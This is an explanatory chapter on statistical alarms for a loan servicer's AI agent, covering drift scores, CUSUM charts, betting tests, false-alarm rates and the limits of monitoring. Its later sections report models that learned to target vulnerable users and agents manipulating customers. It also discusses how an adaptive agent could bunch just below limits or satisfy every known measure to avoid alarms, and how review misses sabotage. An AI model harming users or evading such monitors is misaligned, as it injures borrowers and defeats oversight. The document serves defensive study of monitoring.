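The loan servicer's distributional triggers have to run for as long as its agent does. A test before launch is not enough because, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a system that starts out fair may become unfair as its users, their prompts and the model itself change.

Whoever designs the alarm has five choices to make:

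| Choice | Example at the servicer | The trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Share of applicants who get three or more document requests | A narrow statistic misses other problems, and a broad one also reacts to harmless changes |
| Groups and time window | All applicants, each week | Small groups and short windows locate a problem more precisely but contain fewer cases |
| Reference distribution | Last year's human staff | A fixed reference goes out of date, but constant updating can hide a slow drift |
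| Threshold | 14% of applicants | A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one causes delay |
| Response time | A reviewer opens the files within two days | A fast response needs more staff, and a slow one lets the harm continue |

Statisticians have three main ways to turn records like the servicer's into an alarm. They can measure how far the records are from the reference, add up small excesses until the total crosses a limit, or use a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

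### Distance from a reference

M2, the statistic in the ARIA architecture, compares the whole pattern of actions with the expected one:

M2 = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their midpoint:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p is the observed share of a category, q is the expected share, and the logarithms are natural. M2 is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they have no category in common.

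For document requests, last year's staff supply the expected shares and the agent supplies the observed ones:

| Document requests | Expected (q) | Observed (p) | Midpoint (m) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.550 | 0.0207 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.0014 |
| Three or more | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.0368 |

The contributions add up to 0.0589, so M2 is 1 − 0.0589/0.693, or 0.915. Chance rarely produces a value this low. If the agent behaved exactly like last year's staff, M2 would fall below about 0.997 in only 5% of samples of 400 applications. With 50 applications, the equivalent limit would be about 0.978. The servicer therefore has to set the threshold based on the number of applications it has.

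M2 also does not show whether a change is good or bad. If the agent improved so that 95% of applications took one request, 4% took two and 1% took three or more, M2 would be 0.913, almost the same as for the obstructive agent. If the servicer already knows which harm it fears, a count of applicants with three or more requests is easier to interpret.

M2's advantage is that it can react to changes nobody thought to count. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight categories of action, one of them prohibited. Each of the 200 episodes lasted 300 steps, with 400 sampled decisions per step. Behaviour stayed normal in half the episodes and began to drift between steps 60 and 139 in the other half. For the first 70 steps of the drift, the agents only changed how often they took each permitted action. Then prohibited actions became more common, and the researchers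 counted a violation once these exceeded 10% of decisions.

M2's median warning came 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Both monitors were set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal episodes.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the simulation so that drift appeared first among benign actions. This gave M2 an advantage, because the monitor of prohibited actions had nothing to count during those 70 steps. Both monitors eventually distinguished every drifting episode from every normal one. The result shows that M2 can give an early warning if harmless-looking changes come before the harm, but not how often that happens with real agents. The researchers left comparisons with simpler drift alarms, including cumulative-sum charts, for later work.

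### Adding up small excesses

An agent may get worse so gradually that no single week looks unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess over the expected level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's figure, μ is the expected figure and k is a small allowance for noise. The alarm fires when S reaches a limit, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the shift the chart should detect.

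Suppose the servicer receives 460 applications a week and expects 10% of them to take three or more document requests. Chance alone gives this weekly share a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. To catch a rise of that size, the servicer sets k at 0.7 and h at 7, which is five standard deviations. Each week it adds the amount by which the share exceeds 10.7%:

| Week | Share with three or more requests | Difference from 10.7% | Running total |
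|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.1% | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.6% | +1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 12.0% | +1.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 13.1% | +2.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 11.9% | +1.2 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 12.8% | +2.1 | 8.9 |

The alarm fires in week 7. A simpler alarm that fires when a single week's figure is three standard deviations above average, or 14.2%, would never have fired.

The total never falls below zero. If it could, good treatment of borrowers in the spring would make it negative, and the agent could then treat them badly for much of the summer before the total became positive again.

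For independent, normally distributed weekly figures, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once in 930 weeks and take about 10 weeks to catch a rise of one standard deviation. The single-week alarm would raise a false alarm about once in 740 weeks but take about 44 weeks to catch the same rise. Lowering the CUSUM limit to four standard deviations would cut the delay to about eight weeks but increase false alarms to about one in 340 weeks.

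*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found a similar advantage on a much shorter timescale when detecting where a language model's answer starts to include invented material. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), counting only the cases it caught, while a method that judged each token separately needed 31. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of alarm on agents while they work.

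The servicer can also update the chart after every application instead of every week. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use these weights:

- After a bad outcome, add log(c₁/c₀).
- After a good outcome, add log[(1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)], which is negative.

Here c₀ is the normal rate of bad outcomes, and c₁ is the lowest unacceptable rate. If c₀ is 10% and c₁ is 20%, each application with three or more requests adds 0.69 to the total, and each application with fewer subtracts 0.12.

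*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) restates the classical result that a limit of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. If the servicer wants that average to be at least 10,000 applications, or about 22 weeks, it can start with a limit of 9.2. The chart would then catch a doubling of the rate after roughly 200 applications.

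Waiting times can vary widely around their average, so Hubig and colleagues prefer to set the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. They simulate thousands of years in which nothing is wrong and record the highest total in each. For a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, they set the alarm at the level that only 1% of those years exceeded. They can also adjust the weights for each patient's risk. The servicer could similarly expect more document requests for self-employed borrowers, so that an influx of these borrowers would not set off the alarm.

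### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A standard significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and tests once, but monitoring rarely works that way. Suppose the servicer repeats the two-proportion test each week on all the decisions so far, and raises an alarm the first time z passes 1.96 in either direction. If both groups always have the same chance of approval, the chance of at least one false alarm after 50 equally spaced tests is about 32%.

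Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found an even higher false alarm rate in a method companies use to monitor AI products. They often have a strong language model score a product's answers and watch for changes in how the model's scores compare with human ones. The usual method re-tests the most recent scores at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

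Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the servicer looks. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) also distinguishes a monitor that is probably right at any given step from one that is probably right at all steps at once. A servicer that checks its dashboard each morning needs the second kind, which gives the stronger guarantee.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build such a test from an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on pairs of decisions, one from each group:

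new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)]

Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The stake, λ, may depend on earlier decisions but not on the pair about to be revealed. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler gains 20% when the agent approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B. The gambler loses 20% when the decisions are reversed, and the wealth doesn't change when they are identical.

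If the groups have equal chances, gains and losses balance on average. The gambler's wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The test raises an alarm at $20. To limit the probability of a false alarm to α, the test uses a threshold of 1/α dollars.

A gambler who always stakes 0.2 would typically need about 210 pairs to reach $20 if the approval rates are 60% and 48%, and about 100 if they are 60% and 40%. These figures are optimistic, because 0.2 happens to be a good stake for gaps of this size. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as decisions arrive, which takes longer but means nobody has to know the gap in advance.

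They compared their betting test with ordinary tests repeated on batches of real credit, census and insurance data. In a few cases the ordinary tests found unfairness sooner, but only with false-positive rates above 50%. One correction is to halve the permitted error rate for every new batch, so that the rates never add up to more than 5%. This made the ordinary tests slower than the betting test. The correction also failed to keep false positives down in some runs where the system changed from fair to unfair partway through.

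CUSUM charts and betting tests limit false alarms in different ways. A CUSUM left running long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer can only control how often that happens. A betting test has a 95% chance of never raising one. The servicer might use a CUSUM to decide when to open some files, and a betting test when it needs evidence that can withstand a challenge.

Betting tests can also be more sensitive. In Li's experiments, a betting test detected a silent change in the judge's version in all 60 runs. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms within its limit but detected a real shift towards more lenient scores only 8% of the time. These results come from one kind of data and one setup per test, so they do not establish a general ranking.

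Li's work is also relevant to any servicer that uses a language model to label borrowers' replies as refusals. If the supplier updates that model, the number of refusals may jump even though the agent and the borrowers behave as before. Li's remedy is to keep a fixed set of human-labeled examples and regularly relabel them with the current model. Because the examples never change, any shift in the model's labels must come from the model.

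### How many people does a test need?

For a single comparison of two approval rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a gap of the chosen size four times out of five. For approval rates of 60% and 48%, the test needs 267 people per group. Raising the power to 90% increases that to 358.

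How long that takes depends on the size of the deployment. Suppose a large servicer decides 1,000 applications a week and a small one decides 20, with half from each group:

| Approval rates | People needed per group | Large servicer | Small servicer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 0.2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 60% and 48% | 267 | 0.5 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 60% and 54% | 1,065 | 2.1 weeks | 2 years |
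| 60% and 57% | 4,231 | 8.5 weeks | 8 years |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A small servicer is very unlikely to detect a three-point gap from its own approval rates, and its agent may go through several versions before it has enough data.

The wait is longer when the groups differ in size. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group B, the test for the 12-point gap needs 151 applicants from group B and 1,359 from group A. The small servicer would receive two applications a week from group B, so it would wait about 76 weeks instead of 27.

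CUSUM charts have the same difficulty with small numbers. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals that treated 7, 42 or 105 patients a year for a given condition. In the best case, the chart tracked a common problem, waits of more than 24 hours for hip fracture surgery, and detected a deterioration 99% of the time. Most of the charts had low power, and most of those for the smallest hospitals raised no alarm within the year even though care had worsened.

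A tolerance also increases the amount of data needed. If the servicer accepts a gap of up to five points and tests only whether the true gap is larger, a 12-point gap is only seven points over the limit. In Chugg and colleagues' formula, the waiting time depends mainly on the inverse square of that distance, so it would be about three times as long.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured this effect on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their test compares how often a model gives men and women a positive answer, and stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether the gap exceeds five percentage points. For two models with gaps of about 17 points, the test needed an average of 191 and 215 queries. For two with gaps of about nine points, it needed an average of 2,349 and 2,412,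 and 25% to 30% of runs reached no conclusion within 4,000 queries.

They then compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000. This is like checking, among borrowers who would keep up reduced payments, whether the servicer approves the same share in each group. With gaps of about eight points, 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive. A test that waited for all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time. Stopping early therefore saves a lot of data when the gap is large, but a servicer near its limit may do better to wait.

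### A thousand comparisons

A servicer that monitors ten outcomes for five pairs of groups across 20 lenders makes 1,000 comparisons. If it tests each at the 5% level and there are no real differences, it can expect about 50 false alarms, whether or not the tests are independent. Many of the tests will overlap, so false alarms will tend to come in clusters, and a reviewer may mistake a cluster for confirmation that a difference is real.

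The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each comparison must then be significant at the 0.005% level, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. To detect the gap between 60% and 48% with 80% power, the servicer would need 816 people per group instead of 267. The small servicer would wait 82 weeks instead of 27.

A less strict method limits the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than the permitted share times its rank, divided by 1,000 (the number of comparisons). It flags that comparison and all those ranked before it. If the permitted share is 10% and the procedure flags 40 comparisons, the last of them can have a p-value as high as 0.004. Detecting the 12-point gap at that level takes about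 470 people per group. This method suits alarms that lead only to a file review, because reviewers can tolerate a few false alarms.

The servicer could avoid most of the problem by combining groups to make fewer comparisons, but this can hide harm to one group. In one of Li's experiments, the quality of an AI product fell on a single topic. A monitor that combined all the topics never detected the fall at any of the three sampling rates tested, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it. If the agent obstructs borrowers of only one lender, the average over all 20 lenders may barely change.

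As a compromise, the servicer can choose in advance the few comparisons where harm would be most serious and test those at a less strict significance level. It can still examine the rest, but should confirm anything it finds there on new data.

### Hospital alarms in England

Since 2007, Imperial College London has run thousands of CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates in England's public hospitals among patients with particular diagnoses or operations. The charts adjust for each patient's risk, using factors such as age and other illnesses. They helped trigger the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where later inquiries found severe failings in emergency care.

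The system monitors 122 groups of patients at about 135 hospital trusts (the organisations that run the hospitals), so it has more than 16,000 charts. Its designers gave each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, which still allows up to 17 false alarms a year across all the charts. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) estimate that chance could explain up to 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013.

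*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the health regulator had pursued. The hospitals found care that they could improve in 69% of these cases, and in 25% they thought that failings might have affected patients. In another 14%, the only problem they found was in how staff had coded the records. The 69% figure doesn't establish that the alerts picked out the worst hospitals, because the study had no comparison group without alerts and a careful review might find something to improve at any hospital.

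An improvement after an alarm also doesn't prove that the alarm worked. Deaths in an alerted group averaged 3.8 a month in the three months up to the alert and 2.5 a month in the next three. But the hospitals received their letters at least 13 weeks after the alert, and some may have noticed the problem themselves. Chance would also produce part of the fall, because an alarm tends to fire when a figure is unusually high, and the next figure will usually be closer to normal. The servicer should expect the same effect when it judges whether a repair to its agent worked.

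The median time from crossing the threshold to sending the letter was 15 weeks. At the large servicer, a delay like that would do far more harm than the time needed to gather data. It decides 500 applications a week from group B, so a 12-point gap denies relief to 60 more people each week. The first week's decisions would usually be enough to detect the gap, but another 900 people would be denied relief over the next 15 weeks. At the small servicer, with about one extra refusal a week, gathering the data would take longer than responding.

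### The spoofing precedent

Financial regulators already use statistics like these to find misconduct that consists of ordinary actions. Traders routinely place and cancel orders, often for good reasons, such as a change in price. In spoofing, a trader places orders with no intention of trading, to create a false impression of supply or demand.

Michael Coscia commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of a commodities market and large ones on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small ones, and the program then cancelled the large orders. A federal court convicted Coscia and gave him a 36-month sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

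No single cancellation could have distinguished Coscia from an honest trader, but the totals did:

| Measure | Coscia's record |
|---|---|
| Small orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | About 36% |
| Large orders filled on the same exchange | About 0.08% |
| Large orders that stayed on the market for more than one second | 0.57% |
| Share of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange | 96% |
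| Average order size as a percentage of average trade size | 1,592% |

Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* gives the fill rates, and LexBlog reports the figures on cancellations and timing. According to testimony quoted by the National Law Review, the last measure ranged from 91% to 264% for other traders, whose values served as the reference distribution. The servicer has no comparable data on other servicers' agents, so it has to use its own past or a standard it sets as the baseline.

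US authorities still prosecute spoofing. In June 2026, a hedge fund founder faced five years in prison for it (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*). The futures regulator is also building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

However, the law prohibits placing an order with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", not having a high cancellation rate. Even one order placed with that intent breaks the rule. The statistics were evidence of intent, and The Hedge Fund Journal notes that the appeals court relied heavily on them. It also notes that the law still allows orders that a trader will cancel only if certain events occur. The program's designer also testified for the prosecution that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

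If a manager told the servicer's agent to delay applications, a similar combination of statistics and testimony could prove it. If the agent instead learned to delay them by pursuing a collection target, the statistics would be the same, but no one could testify to an instruction. That would matter less in Ana's case, because the general ban on harassing debtors does not require proof of intent.

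## What harms do statistical alarms miss?

The loan servicer's agent can harm people without setting off any of the servicer's alarms, even if the servicer has thousands of records and sets its thresholds carefully. Other harms can set off an alarm that staff overlook among hundreds of false ones.

### Campaigns against one person

A simple count could flag Ana's file because she received so many contacts in a week, but pressure on one person can be much harder to notice. Suppose another borrower, Daniel, asks the agent five times in a year for a small concession, such as a later payment date. The agent refuses every time because it has learned that he pays anyway.

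Last year's staff refused 40% of such requests, so the chance of five refusals in a row was 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If 10,000 borrowers made five requests each, about 100 would get five refusals by chance. Daniel's record can't look more unusual than theirs, because he made only five requests. A streak would have to reach 11 refusals to be rarer than one in 10,000. The average refusal rate is even less useful, since the agent's treatment of Daniel adds only about three refusals among 50,000 decisions.

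Training can produce this kind of selective harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on users' ratings. In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful replies, the models learned to recognise those users from their earlier messages and behaved harmfully only towards them.

At the servicer, 2% would be 200 borrowers, enough for a statistical test if the servicer knew what they had in common. But the agent may have picked them because of something in their messages that the servicer's records don't capture. An experiment can help because the experimenter decides which fictional borrowers are vulnerable. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) compares how 15 models treat a control group and vulnerable customers, including those who are distressed or short of money. GPT-6.1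 Sol pushed customers in at most 2.1% of cases under any of the five test conditions, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in up to 95.3%. Such a test could show that the servicer's agent exploits vulnerable people, but someone would still have to read Daniel's file to find out that he was one of them.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose that next year 1,600 borrowers apply for payment relief, and that half the applicants of every kind can afford the reduced payments. The agent's decisions are as follows:

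| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50% |
| Self-employed | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Employed people in group B are 20 points behind employed people in group A, and the reverse is true of self-employed people. An alarm that compares only groups A and B detects no gap, and neither does one that compares only employed and self-employed people. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic, M2, can likewise miss harm that leaves the totals it tracks unchanged.

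The servicer could check combinations of characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics form 1,024 combinations, which leaves fewer than two applicants in each on average. Checking the characteristics in pairs is more practical. There are 45 pairs, and each divides the applicants into four cells of about 400 people.

Errors can also cancel out within a cell. Of the 400 employed applicants in group A, 200 can afford the payments. The agent could approve 200 people but choose 50 of them wrongly, giving relief to 50 people who can't sustain the payments and denying it to 50 who can. The approval rate would be correct even though 100 people got the wrong decision. To detect this, the servicer has to count the two kinds of mistake separately, which again requires approving a random sample of the people it would have refused.

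### A reference that includes the harm

The servicer set its limit at 18 contacts a week because only 1% of borrowers exceeded that number last year. If an aggressive team had contacted 2% of borrowers 35 times a week that year, the same method would have set the limit at 35, and Ana's week would not have exceeded it.

Removing abusive cases from the reference would help, but someone first has to find them and decide what counts as abusive. The servicer can also ask how many contacts its work requires. If a borrower needs one notice of the debt, two reminders and a reply to each question, 18 contacts in a week is hard to justify, regardless of how many last year's staff made.

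Updates can also make a sound reference misleading. Suppose 10% of applicants originally get three or more document requests, and that share rises by 1.5 percentage points every quarter. The servicer compares each quarter with the one before and sets its alarm for a rise of more than three points. Apart from chance variation, the alarm never fires, although the share reaches 22% after two years. A comparison with the original 10% would have set it off in the third quarter. A cumulative-sum chart has the same problem if the servicer keeps resetting the chart's expected level.

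De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that institutions keep the old reference for audit whenever they update it. The servicer could then use recent figures to detect sudden changes and the original ones to detect slow changes.

Some updates are legitimate, and the servicer can calculate how large they should be. Suppose 30% of self-employed applicants and 5% of the others normally need three or more requests. If self-employed people rise from 20% to 25% of applicants, the expected share of all applicants needing three or more requests rises from 10% to 11.25%. The change in applicants therefore justifies 1.25 of the 12 extra percentage points, and the agent's conduct may explain the rest.

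### One harmful campaign in 10,000

When harm is rare, most alarms are false. In the earlier example, 1 borrower in 100 was under harmful pressure, and nearly three in ten alarms were correct for a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Suppose instead that only 1 campaign in 10,000 is harmful. In a million campaigns, the same monitor would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 80 of its 20,078 alarms, or 0.4%, would be correct.

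The general formula is:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate)

This monitor multiplies the odds by 40, which turns 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 250.

Published tests can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false in practice, because they contain so many harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they tested had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

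*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failures by airline and retail service agents. About 97% to 99% of its flags were correct on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. At one of its settings, the expected share of correct flags would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

A false-positive rate can also be low per message but high per person. If a check wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about half of borrowers who receive 35 harmless messages will have at least one flagged. In practice, false alarms often cluster on the same cases, so fewer people are flagged. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of information leaks with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. The detector flagged 59% of episodes, whereas independent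 errors would have produced 69%.

A second stage of review can remove many false alarms. Suppose a language model reads every flagged file and confirms 90% of the harmful cases but also 5% of the harmless ones. A person with the same error rates then reads the files that the model confirmed. For a million campaigns, the results are:

| Stage | Cases examined | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
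|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical alarm | 1,000,000 | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Language model | 20,078 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Human reviewer | 1,072 | 65 | 50 | 56% |

However, the process now misses 35 of the 100 harmful campaigns instead of 20. If the servicer has one campaign per account each month, its 10,000 accounts produce about 200 alarms a month. At 15 minutes per file, staff would also need about 50 hours a month to read all the files, or less than three hours if the language model read them first.

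These figures assume that the two stages make errors independently. If polite wording misleads both the model and the reviewer, the second reading adds little. Human review can also be much less accurate than in this example. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), reviewers flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments but also 17 of 49 harmless ones. With those error rates, a second stage would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and it would discard almost half of the real cases. Ana's file would probably be easier to judge than a long research transcript, but the servicer should measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on them.

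### Why conduct gathers just below a limit

Since 1972, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day (US Government Accountability Office, *Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the reports (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2023). Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986.

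A deposit slightly above the reporting limit leads to a report, and one slightly below doesn't. Splitting money into smaller deposits takes effort, so people who do it have little reason to go far below the limit. Their deposits collect just under it, a pattern economists call bunching.

Bunching just below a reporting threshold can itself be evidence of structuring, the crime of arranging transactions to avoid a report. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes a man convicted of structuring who made all but two of his transactions in amounts between $9,000 and $9,900. On one occasion he handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, and when the teller began to prepare a report, he took $100 back from each stack.

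Jensen and colleagues developed a test for bunching. They fit a smooth curve to the transactions well away from a limit and use it to estimate how many there should be near the limit. They then add the excess just below the limit to the shortfall above it. The servicer could do the same with its limit of 18 contacts a week. Suppose the curve predicts 60 borrowers with 17 or 18 contacts and 100 with more, but the records show 150 and 10. The excess and the shortfall are both 90, which suggests that the agent, or whoever configures it, is responding to the limit.

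The test needs a lot of data. In simulations with 50,000 and 250,000 transactions, it reliably detected structuring that affected 0.5% of them. When structuring affected 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller set and detected it in the larger set with two of three settings.

Banks also set their own confidential limits, which can leak. Jensen and colleagues found no bunching at two such limits at the Danish bank Spar Nord. When the bank dropped one of them, the pattern of transactions did not noticeably change. This is reassuring, but a few customers who knew the limits could have gone undetected.

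Secrecy also has a drawback, since a company can't follow a rule it doesn't know. A regulator can avoid this by publishing the rule, such as the ban on harassment, and keeping confidential only the exact figures that prompt it to review a file. But an AI agent whose training penalises alarms can learn to stay below the limit without being told the number.

### Wider counts and random reviews

In 1987, the Treasury responded to structuring by requiring banks to add together a person's cash transactions during a business day, including those at different branches. The servicer, which already counts contacts per borrower, could similarly count them over a month as well as a week.

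Counting more activity together requires more records and can combine unrelated transactions. Bank staff told GAO that the rules were sometimes unclear. One large bank recorded who made each transaction of $500 or more, in case the day's total later passed $10,000. Another had seen reports that named more than 750 parties. Some investigators found that large combined reports made it harder to trace money.

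The 1987 rule combines deposits only if they are made on the same day. FinCEN tells banks to report deposits spread over several days as suspicious if the customer intends to evade the rule and the amounts are large enough. Banks therefore have to judge the customer's purpose, which they cannot do from a total alone.

The $10,000 limit has also never risen with inflation. An inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Banks filed about 167 million reports in the decade to 2023, and law enforcement opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. An old limit can therefore fill a system with reports of ordinary conduct, though an unopened report may still have deterred someone. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that lawmakers pressed FinCEN in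 July 2026 to raise the limit. By September the Treasury was considering higher limits and whether to take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Random review doesn't depend on a limit. It is a good way to find a tactic that the agent uses on a few hundred people, but a poor way to find a single victim. If the servicer reads 100 of its 10,000 files at random each month, it has an 87% chance of opening at least one file from a campaign that affects 2% of borrowers, but only a 1% chance of opening Daniel's file.

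The threat of a random check may also discourage misconduct. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of firms that report their own profits. If the penalty is *π* times the evaded tax, the authority has to audit 1/*π* of the reports to make evasion pointless. With a penalty of four times the tax, that share is a quarter. A firm that evades $100 then expects to pay 0.25 × $400 = $100, so it gains nothing.

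The authority in the model cannot afford to audit that many reports at every level of profit, so it stops auditing at a cutoff. Firms with higher profits then all report exactly the cutoff, so reports bunch again. If different types of firm have different cutoffs, firms also have a reason to lie about their type. A cheaper check on type removes that incentive, but reports still bunch at the profit cutoffs.

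This theoretical result assumes that firms know the policy and weigh the penalties. An AI agent pays no fines, so random review would change its behavior only if someone used the findings to retrain or restrict it. Review could still deter a manager who would be accountable for the agent's conduct.

### Can an adaptive agent satisfy every measure?

One view is that each new alarm only changes the form of the harm, because an agent that learns from feedback can treat any known statistic as one more condition to satisfy. If the servicer penalises more than 18 contacts a week, the agent can send 18 and make each one more effective. If the servicer caps the gap between groups, the agent can close it by approving the wrong people.

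The models that learned to exploit 2% of users did so without any instruction to hide their behaviour, and the other 98% would have had little to report. Published detection rates may be too high, because Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the 11 evaluations tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Pramod and colleagues expect their own benchmark to overstate real safety, since a real adversary can always try something the designers didn't think of.

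The opposing argument is that an agent has to satisfy all the measures at once, which leaves less room for harm. At Ana's rate, the agent would contact a borrower 150 times in 30 days. The weekly limit of 18 reduces that to about 77, and a monthly limit of 40 would reduce it further. An agent that knows both limits can avoid ever producing an alarm, but only by sending no more than 40 messages a month.

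More than 100,000 attempts to get past the stateful monitor built by Brown and colleagues give this argument some support. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, and it caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead it with false information. But careful disguise could still partly defeat it, and its advantage over a standard monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew.

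How the servicer combines its measures matters as much as how many it has. Suppose it has three, each with 50% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If 1 campaign in 10,000 is harmful, the results are:

| The servicer investigates when | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure raises an alarm | 87.5% | 5.9% | 0.15% |
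| At least two do | 50% | 0.12% | 4% |
| All three do | 12.5% | 0.0008% | 61% |

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms: requiring more indicators to match reduces false alarms but eventually excludes many real targets. Requiring more matches also helps an adaptive agent, which under the strictest rule can avoid an investigation by satisfying only one of the three measures.

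The calculation depends on the measures being independent, which is hard to achieve. Counts of calls, emails and total contacts all come from the same log, and an agent that sends fewer but more manipulative messages would pass all three checks. Calling borrowers to ask whether they missed rent to make a payment uses different evidence, as does reading a random sample of files. The agent could not easily influence either one by changing how often it sends messages.

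No known statistic can guarantee good treatment, as the pessimists argue, but their argument is weaker against a mixture of limits, outcome measures and random reviews. The servicer can strengthen that mixture by leaving some measures out of the agent's training. If every alarm becomes a penalty in training, the agent has a reason to learn how to avoid every alarm. It has no such reason with a measure used only for checking, although people who see the results may still adjust the agent to improve them.

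Even a good mixture would do little for Daniel. Five refusals break no limit, and he may have paid his rent on time.

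## Who can see the whole pattern, and what should follow an alarm?

Ana's 35 contacts were easy to count because the loan servicer had all of them in one log. Suppose instead that she owes money to three companies, and each company's AI agent contacts her 15 times in a week. No agent exceeds the servicer's limit of 18, but Ana receives 45 contacts, and she may be the only person who knows the total.

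Others hold parts of the record:

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Requests and replies from every company that uses the model | Payments, borrowers' groups and work done by other models |
| Servicer | Its own loan files, decisions and contacts | Ana's other debts, or that she paid with her rent money |
| Platform, such as a text-message company | The number and timing of messages from many senders | Decisions about relief and the reasons for them |
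| Regulator | Complaints, and any records it requests | Conduct that nobody has reported and it has not examined |
| Ana | Every contact, and what it cost her | How the agents treat other borrowers |

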